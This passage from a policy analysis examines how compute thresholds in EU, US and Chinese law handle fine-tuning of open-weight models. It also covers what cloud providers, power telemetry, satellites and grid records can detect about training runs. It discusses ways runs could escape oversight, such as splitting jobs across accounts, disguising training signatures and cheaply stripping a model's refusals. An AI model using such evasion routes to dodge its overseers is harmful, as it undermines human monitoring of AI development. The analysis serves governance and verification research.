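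### Repeated modifications, and those below the line

Cursor updates its models as often as several times a day. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier must add successive modifications together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they must. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could split one large modification into several small ones and never become a provider.

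It is also unclear how to count compute when several companies modify a model in turn. If one company modifies K2.5 using 20 per cent of its original training compute and publishes the result, and another then modifies that version using a further 20 per cent, neither has reached the one-third threshold alone. Neither therefore becomes the provider of the final version, even though the modifications together used more than a third of the original compute.

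Orrick reads the Act as leaving the original provider responsible for modifications below the threshold, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick recommends that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. This is difficult for downloadable models, because a provider that restricts modification can lose the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models, and a duty to report would be very hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous downloaders.

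In practice, for most fine-tuned versions of open models, the EU rules don't require anyone who knows what the modifier did to document it.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed closely related laws on frontier models, starting with California in September 2025. The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and, in the words of *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

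Under this wording, fine-tuning compute counts toward the threshold. A laboratory that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is therefore above it. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must add the base model's compute.

California law probably does not require an insurer to report fine-tuning an open model on a few thousand letters, even if the model took 10²⁶ operations to pre-train. The law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the law's threshold. The insurer's fine-tuning does not use that much.

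An amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 gave New York's RAISE Act the same definition. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), closely follows the text of California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The amendment removed that provision and a requirement that training costs exceed $100 million. The distillation provision was the only part of these laws that linked a small training run to the capability of the model it drew on.

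Illinois's law is less clear about whether modifying a frontier model makes someone a frontier developer. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Unlike California's law, it does not explicitly require the person to have used that much compute themselves. The specifications include compute from the original training run, so a strict regulator could argue that this compute counts toward anyone who modifies the model. A hobbyist who spent $500 removing refusals from a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would then be a frontier developer. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably count only the compute the hobbyist used.

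Neither K2.5 nor Composer 2.5 crosses the threshold under any of these readings, since Composer 2.5 reaches only about 40 per cent of 10²⁶ operations even with the base model included. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the threshold today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Whether inherited compute counts will become a pressing question if developers publish the weights of some of those models.

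A frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state a summary of any risks they have assessed from using their models internally. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states require developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

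New York and Illinois also require the large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. It does not list training runs, so an official could not learn from the statements that a particular run had taken place.

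California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model if the base model exceeded 10²⁶ operations and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. It would not have covered Composer 2.5, whose estimated compute is slightly above the fine-tuning threshold, because the base model, K2.5, falls far short of 10²⁶ operations.

### The federal government

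Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, directed the Department of Commerce to collect information about training runs. Companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10²⁶ operations were to report their activities, who held the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. State laws have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

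The order also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The clusters needed for full fine-tuning of K2.5 (208 H100s) or K3 (560) would have been far below that threshold.

Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order. The order did not explain how to treat a company that modified someone else's model. The narrower reading, which counts only the modifier's compute, would have excluded almost all fine-tuning.

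Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued later, set up a voluntary review of frontier models. It contains no compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. It reportedly exempts open-weight models. If so, the review leaves out the models that outsiders can most easily fine-tune. In any case, the review is voluntary, so the order does not require anyone to report a fine-tuning run.

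### China's filing rules

China regulates generative AI services rather than training runs. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials have applied that description broadly to chatbots.

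No compute threshold applies. A company that fine-tunes a model for a few hundred dollars and offers it to the public as a chatbot may have to file, while one that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and uses it only internally does not. Companies that offer a service through another firm's filed model have often been able to use a simpler registration with their local office. A company that has changed the weights has a weaker case for doing so, because its model is no longer the one the regulator examined.

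The authorities therefore learn from the filing about some very small runs that no Western law would cover. But the company files when it is preparing to launch, and the filing focuses on what users might see in the service's output. It isn't designed to reveal that a laboratory or an army has made a model better at breaking into computers.

### Three runs under every regime

The table applies these rules to three training runs on K2.5: one on a billion tokens, one on a trillion, and one with the estimated compute of Composer 2.5. The answers are for a private company with more than $500 million in revenue that trains the model and then offers it to the public in each jurisdiction. They are a non-lawyer's interpretation of the legal texts.

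| Regime | Billion tokens (1.9 × 10²⁰) | Trillion tokens (1.9 × 10²³) | Composer 2.5's size (3.4 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: modifier becomes a provider (above 2 × 10²⁴ for K2.5) | No | No | Yes, if the model is general-purpose |
| EU: provider must notify the Commission (above 10²⁵ in total) | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| California (above 10²⁶) | No | No | No |
| New York (above 10²⁶, from January 2027) | No | No | No |
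| Illinois (above 10²⁶) | No | No | No |
| US Order 14110 (above 10²⁶, revoked) | No | No | No |
| US Order 14409 | No, voluntary | No, voluntary | No, voluntary |
| China | Filing for many public services | Filing for many public services | Filing for many public services |

The trillion-token run would have to be about ten times larger to make its operator a provider in the EU. A run the size of Composer 2.5's triggers a duty only in the EU. Starting the smaller runs from K3 would not bring them to the authorities' attention, because the trillion-token run on K3 takes 6.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of the fallback figure for a systemic-risk model.

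If the company used the model only for its own research, most of the remaining duties would disappear as well.

### Military work and models kept in-house

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. If the contractor sells the same system to hospitals, the exemption does not cover that use.

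A defence ministry that fine-tunes K3 for its own analysts would normally have no duty to notify, even without the exemption, because it does not supply a model commercially. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, and research and development before a model reaches the market.

New York and Illinois instead exempt governments by defining a "person" as a nongovernmental body. A contractor that trained a frontier model for the Pentagon would still be a frontier developer. Making the model available to the Pentagon would normally count as deploying it to a third party, so the contractor would have to publish a report, although all three states let developers redact details for national security. New York also exempts academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

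Keeping a model in-house does not necessarily exempt a company from the EU's AI Act. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that used its fine-tuned model to decide claims could meet that description even if no customer ever used the model directly. The insurer would still have no duties as a provider, because its training run is far too small. But a hedge fund or weapons maker that did a training run the size of Composer 2.5's could not assume that internal use put it outside the Act.

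American state laws don't require a developer that never deploys its model to publish a transparency report, but a large frontier developer must still submit summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state. That duty matters for AI laboratories, which use their best models internally for months before release. It doesn't apply to anyone below 10²⁶ operations.

These exemptions cover much of what the four classes of actor capable of a large run might do. States can rely on defence exemptions, and technology firms and laboratories usually have no duty to report while a model remains a research project. The law applies to criminals, but they will ignore it.

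### Does fine-tuning undermine thresholds?

Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and Pablo Villalobos argue in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that a threshold works only if a developer needs a lot of training compute to obtain a dangerous model. Several techniques reduce the training compute needed while preserving or even improving the model's capabilities. A developer who uses them could fall below a threshold, deliberately or not.

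They discuss four techniques. Fine-tuning improves a finished model with little additional compute. Model reuse, which includes distillation, uses an old model to help train a new one. Model expansion enlarges a small trained model, so the developer does not have to train the large one from scratch. Developers can also give a model more computation when it answers questions, which raises its performance without any training.

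Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about Order 14110 and the EU Act before the Commission issued its guidelines and the states passed their laws. Lawmakers have since closed part of the gap. In Europe and the three states, a company must now count its own fine-tuning in its total compute. In Europe, anyone who enlarges an existing model must also count the compute used to train the original weights, at least when determining whether the new model poses systemic risk.

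The rules still work badly when one organisation trains the base model and another modifies it. The EU adds their compute together only after the modifier has become a provider, which normally requires the modifier's own compute to pass the one-third test. California and New York apparently never add the two. Distillation also remains a gap, because the EU excludes the compute used to train the parent model and New York has deleted its distillation provision.

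The Commission has a good reason for setting such a high threshold. Many businesses adapt models made by others, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many companies in the EU don't develop their own. Requiring each of them to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data would cost a great deal and give the authorities very little information. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and describes it as a rule for the future.

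It also has a reason for setting the threshold as a fraction of the original compute instead of a fixed number. Training on the same text takes more operations in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would cover adjustments to large models that it would exempt in small ones. Using a fraction is a sensible way to share out paperwork fairly, but it is a much weaker measure of risk. The threshold rises with the compute used to train the base model, and the models trained with the most compute are usually the ones that could do the most harm.

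The Commission also expects a change in systemic risk to become hard for the original provider to foresee when a modification uses about one third of the original training compute, though its guidelines cite no evidence for this. The independent test of K2.5 suggests that compute is a poor guide to what a provider can foresee. Removing almost all of the model's refusals cost less than $500, about a ten-thousandth of the cost of reaching that threshold. An original provider can certainly foresee that someone will do this, so it is reasonable to make the provider plan for it. It is much harder to foresee which field of science or warfare a modifier will spend several million dollars on, and such a run can still fall below the threshold.

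Sparing ordinary businesses is not a good reason to leave those larger runs out. A run of 10²⁴ operations on K2.5, half of what the one-third rule allows, costs about $2 million to $3 million in rented H100 time, and very few of the companies the Commission wants to protect would attempt one.

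## What a cloud provider can see

Most fine-tuning runs on very large models do not have to be reported, but a run on rented chips always leaves records with the cloud provider. If a company rents 208 H100s for 27 days to train K2.5 on a trillion tokens, the provider learns a good deal about the customer and the amount of computing, but normally very little about the model or the data.

### From sign-up to the bill

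Cloud companies already ask new customers for a name, a billing address and card details, and they log the internet addresses, devices and times of each visit, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). These records identify an account better than they identify the organisation behind it. A provider can confirm that a card works without learning who owns the company, and the customer may be a reseller. When Cursor had Fireworks AI generate its model's attempts, a data centre renting GPUs to Fireworks would have had no particular reason to know about Cursor.

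To reserve the hardware, the customer has to state the type of chip, the number of servers and the rental period. An order for 26 linked servers over four weeks narrows the possible uses, since hardly anyone needs that much for ordinary office computing. But a company that wanted to serve K2.5 to many users might place the same order.

Once the job starts, the provider can measure the data entering and leaving the cluster, the traffic between servers and the power they draw, all of which it already monitors to keep the equipment working. A download of K3's weights would show up as about 1.56 terabytes of incoming data, though encryption normally hides what the data is. Some providers also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. They don't collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

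What a provider can see depends on the type of rental. On a bare-metal server, where the customer also controls the operating system, the provider may have no access to the chips' own readings and have to rely on its network switches and power meters. The operator of a managed fine-tuning service can see much more. The customer picks a base model from a list and uploads examples, so the operator knows which model it is training and could read the data.

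The bill for this run lists about 133,000 GPU-hours, from which the provider can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. At the H100's rated speed, that is 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Even the higher figure is about half of the European one-third line for K2.5. The provider can therefore use the bill alone to rule out a run above that line, as long as the customer rented nothing elsewhere, but can't tell from it whether the customer trained anything.

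### Know-your-customer checks and reports

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for companies that rent out AI chips, similar to the rules that make banks verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. The American government would set a compute threshold, meant to spare customers who weren't developing frontier models, and revise it over time. It would also tell providers which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. To make the scheme work, the government would have to build the capacity to run it and persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

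*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for providers, who would help protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify what customers told the authorities, and cut off those who broke the rules. For example, if a developer reported a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations but had paid for enough hours to do 10²⁶, the provider's records would give the authority reason to ask questions.

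Heim and colleagues argue that billing data and basic hardware readings are probably enough to recognise large-scale training and estimate its compute. They accept that, without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot check what data the customer trained on or whether the customer tested the model.

Both proposals deliberately leave out most fine-tuning. Heim and colleagues have in mind jobs costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while the trillion-token run costs about half a million. A run of Composer 2.5's estimated size would cost roughly $65 million to $93 million at the H100 prices given earlier, so their scheme would cover it.

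### What American law asks of providers

The US Department of Commerce proposed part of this scheme as a rule in January 2024. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had also directed it to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Commerce based the proposed rule on this order and on an earlier one about foreign hackers' use of American servers. It does not appear to have issued a final rule. The identity checks would not have covered American customers.

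Washington has since focused on whether Chinese companies can rent chips that they may not buy. Cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Companies based in China could therefore apparently rent advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, authority over such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

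Without waiting for the bill, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule covers companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

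An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Full fine-tuning of K3 needs 560, so a Chinese company could rent enough for such a run at a foreign data centre without putting the data centre over the limit. But the limit applies to the total capacity that linked data centres provide to Chinese companies, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), so a site with several Chinese customers would reach it sooner. Data centres that already provide this access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

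The rule also brings in KYC checks indirectly. BIS expects exporters to record how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, and to treat a refusal to explain as a warning sign. These checks could expose a restricted company behind a rental, but they mainly concern ownership. The type of work matters for one exemption, which covers commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, unless they include generative models. Relying on this exemption requires someone to know what the chips are being used for.

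### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a computer is running from signals such as power draw and network traffic, without reading the code or data. In training, the GPUs repeat a forward pass, backward pass and weight update thousands of times. In a large cluster they do this in step, because each GPU has to wait for the slowest, so their power draw rises and falls together. In inference, the workload varies with users' requests. The GPUs process each prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then generate the answer one token at a time, which uses less power.

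This difference affects how operators plan their data centres. They sometimes install more servers than the power supply could support at full load, expecting that the servers won't all peak together. An earlier study, summarised in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), found about 21 per cent headroom for this with inference but only about 3 per cent with training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, was correct about 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed 1.1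 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Five seconds of data worked almost as well as thirty. Accuracy fell, in some cases badly, when Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in ways that were not in the classifier's own training data.

A provider could also measure the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the GPU's power at each weight update, which occurs because memory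 speed limits that step.

Another approach is to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 while it served a small model or sat idle, and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches containing training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But it needs a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time.

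One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to give a reliable rate, but that rate would be high for a large data centre. If every GPU in a 208-GPU cluster had its own monitor with that rate, the provider would get about 24 false alarms an hour.

A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler to run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the roughly once-a-second cycle of a large training run in a facility's total power draw. They had no measurements from a real facility, so all their power data was simulated. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. It detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so large batches of ordinary inference might also trigger it.

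### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have no label of their own

None of these experiments tested whether a classifier can distinguish the fine-tuning of very large models from pre-training and inference. For training, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only full fine-tuning, LoRA and a variant that processes several batches before each update, and they labelled all of these "training". Rahman and Tajdari included 42 LoRA runs and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, a fifteenth of K2.5's total, but their classifier also only distinguishes training from everything else.

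A physical reason for using a single label is that fine-tuning goes through the same cycle as pre-training. It differs mainly in starting from finished weights, which has little effect on power draw. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) published power measurements from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, and used the fine-tuning runs to represent training in general. Kimpson and colleagues simulated fine-tuning with a somewhat slower cycle, but its range overlapped with that of other training, and they included it only as background. They also note that their method could not tell which run a signal belonged to or how large the run was.

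A provider might do better by combining signals, which none of these experiments tried. If a job downloads a terabyte or two and then shows the power pattern of training, the customer is more likely to be fine-tuning a large open model than building one from scratch.

Reinforcement learning is harder to label because generating attempts, which is inference, can take up most of the GPU time. A classifier applied to a random GPU at a random moment would usually label the work as inference, correctly for that moment. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that each of their training recordings contained at least one complete weight update. But in reinforcement learning the GPUs can spend many minutes generating attempts between updates, so a five-second recording could easily contain no updates.

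The work may also be split between data centres, as it was for Composer 2. A provider that hosted only Fireworks AI's part would have seen a model answering prompts and, after each training step, receiving a few gigabytes of data. A provider that counted only the hours it had labelled as training would miss most of the GPU-hours in such a run.

Regular delivery of new weights may be the best clue. A model that serves ordinary users normally keeps the same weights for days or weeks, while the copies that generate attempts in reinforcement learning get new ones after every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring a computer's memory for changes to the weights, and expects this to become feasible within three years. It considers arithmetic precision a poor clue, because developers also train large models in 8-bit formats. Researchers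 still need to test these methods on reinforcement learning, which these experiments did not include.

### Adding up a customer's jobs

A developer could divide a large run among several accounts or cloud companies, so that no single job passes a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist argue that authorities could probably detect this, but they assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. They also assume that each company records the basic measurements for every job, verifies its customers' identities, and reports large jobs to the other companies or to a central body. Finally, they assume that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because after three years or more the model would be out of date.

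The method begins with a coarse filter that compares each job's total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers with fixed limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. Seferis and Fist set the limit for total operations low, at around 10²⁴ compared with the legal threshold of 10²⁶, because they would rather inspect some jobs unnecessarily than miss a large run.

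For every possible period, the method then adds up the compute of a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, and of those that exchanged a lot of data while running at the same time. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within three to four years, somebody inspects the jobs. Disguising a job does little to keep these totals down, since fake activity can only add to the job's operations and traffic.

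The assumptions about cooperation are much weaker than the arithmetic. Cloud companies do not yet share these reports systematically, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the United States, Europe and China would have to coordinate. For fine-tuning, the assumption about the number of companies also fails, because many smaller companies rent out clusters of a few hundred GPUs.

The method is also designed for runs much larger than most fine-tuning. A customer would need about 1,000 H100s at their rated speed to reach 10²⁶ operations in three years, so a speed limit based on that figure would be too high to cover the 208 used for full fine-tuning of K2.5. With the European threshold of 10²⁵, the limit falls to about 100 H100s. That would cover every customer with enough H100s for full fine-tuning of K2.5, but also many doing other work.

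Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method does not solve the cheap removal of safety training from open-weight models. A $500 run does not need several accounts, and it would not look important even if the provider added up all of the customer's jobs.

### Nine hits and a thousand false alarms

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs, 10 of which would interest an authority, and has a test that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

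correct alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If an investigator spends two hours on each alarm, finding the nine jobs takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. For half the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one ordinary job in 11,000. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about one in 33 non-training samples. Watching each job longer would remove some of these errors, but not those from ordinary jobs that resemble training the whole time.

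Detecting training is also not enough to identify harmful jobs, because most training is harmless. If 20,000 of the 100,000 jobs involve training, even a perfect training detector flags all 20,000, including the insurer's job.

The provider already knows the size of each job, so it can make each alarm much more likely to be correct by testing only the large ones. Suppose only 500 jobs use 200 or more linked GPUs, and these include all 10 jobs of interest. The same test would then give 9 correct alarms and about 5 false ones, and an authority could easily follow up all 14. This could work for full fine-tuning of K2.5 or K3, but not for a LoRA run on one server or a short run that removes a model's refusals, because those look like thousands of other small jobs.

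### Customer privacy

Customers have good reasons to object to closer monitoring. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own, so a record of when a rival began a large run and how long it lasted would be valuable to them. Seferis and Fist suggest reports could use customer identifiers instead of legal names. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could drive AI work to countries with weaker rules and make American providers less attractive to foreign governments.

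Rahman and Tajdari stress that their once-a-second readings reveal nothing about a customer's data or weights. Much finer measurements may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model routed its tokens. A provider that sampled power millions of times a second might therefore collect data that exposes its customers' secrets. Once-a-second readings are safer, if they are accurate enough.

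Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is working on it, will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing anything else. They say the technology needs more research and development.

### Chips that nobody rents out

An organisation that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to check its identity, record its usage or bill it. Heim and colleagues want companies with their own data centres to treat internal use like an outside customer's. That would cover the largest AI developers, but each would be reporting on itself.

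Smaller owners would be harder to include. Twenty servers with eight B300s each have enough memory for full fine-tuning of K3, and a LoRA run fits on one server. A bank, a university or a defence ministry could own that much hardware for ordinary reasons. The company that sold the servers knows who bought them but normally can't see what they run.

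## What can be seen from outside the data centre

When an organisation fine-tunes K3 on its own servers, an authority may have no right to enter the building. It can still look at the site from above, study electricity use, track chip sales and talk to people who know about the project. These methods all work much better on large projects than on small ones.

Most fine-tuning is tiny by this standard. The 208 H100s needed for full fine-tuning of K2.5 draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or 0.3 megawatts together. The 560 needed for K3 draw about 0.8 megawatts. Epoch AI gives a figure of 946 megawatts for the computing equipment at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, more than 3,000 times as much as the K2.5 cluster. It ranks Colossus 2 second to an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts.

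### Satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the site implied.

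The method depends on recognising the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which led to an unrealistic power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. It now expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI, a small research group that relies mostly on public sources, estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage was about 15 per cent when the project began in late 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

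The 46 per cent figure is not the chance that Epoch AI would find a hidden site, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, the news, social media or existing databases before looking for it in satellite images. For example, it read in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, searched images of Madison County and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The owners of such sites are not hiding them, and they apply for permits for their diesel generators and often boast about their capacity.

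Epoch AI also concentrates on the largest sites and acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts, which is more than 300 times the power of the K2.5 cluster. Some large sites are hard to assess too. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

The best public evidence on searching for data centres without a tip comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify them in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program recognised every test site above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, but four is a very small sample. The paper acknowledges that a more determined search might find smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have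 better methods than they publish.

Small data centres use the same cooling equipment as other buildings, which is a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 megawatts. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
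| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because its cooling towers are large for a building that can cover only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3 per cent of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower. The clusters for K2.5 and K3 both fall between the last two rows of the table. A bank or a university could put either in an existing building without anything unusual showing in a satellite image.

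Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures, but these too show only the outside of the building. Flying over it requires permission, which a government with something to hide would refuse.

Cursor's training of Composer 2 may have been large enough to see. If it used the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for seven weeks, as Cursor's statements suggest, it drew about 14 megawatts. A single new building drawing that much power would be just above the minimum size that Clymer's program could recognise. But Cursor spread the training over three regions, and an existing data centre looks the same from above whichever customer is using it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect large training runs to become harder to detect as new methods reduce the communication needed between sites. However, the largest decentralised run so far was only about 0.1 per cent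 of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Even when analysts have found and measured a site well, they usually can't tell what its owner uses it for. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centres to experiment, train models and serve users, and that the contracts showing who rents which part are often secret. Thermal images from a drone can help show whether a building is operating, but a hot chip looks the same whether it is pre-training a new model, fine-tuning K3 or answering customers' questions. The K2.5 cluster would take up only about 0.02 per cent of Colossus 2, so nobody looking at the roof would notice if SpaceXAI fine-tuned a model there.

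### Electricity

AI data centres use nearly as much electricity at night as during the day, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Somebody with a utility's records could therefore look for customers with a high, flat load.

High power demand narrows the search for a large site considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American energy statisticians have identified 137 of these mines. An authority could check the sites on a list of that length one by one.

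At 0.1 megawatts, the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres. Millions of other American customers use comparable amounts of power, including shops with large refrigerators and businesses that never close. The K2.5 cluster, at 0.3 megawatts, would be very hard to pick out among them.

The authority also needs help from the utility, or a spy inside it. A determined owner can avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state could power quite a large site covertly.

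*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests estimating the number of operations a site has performed from the electricity it receives. An inspector who knew the energy supplied and the type of chip could work out the most computation the site might have done. The trillion-token run on K2.5 takes 133,000 H100-hours, or about 186 megawatt-hours at 1.4 kilowatts per H100. The billion-token run uses a thousandth of that energy, 186 kilowatt-hours, which is roughly what an average American home uses in a week.

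Better chips make power use a weaker signal every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site could do four times as much computation after three years without using more electricity. If satellites still missed everything below 10 megawatts, they would then miss sites with the computing power of up to about 40,000 H100s.

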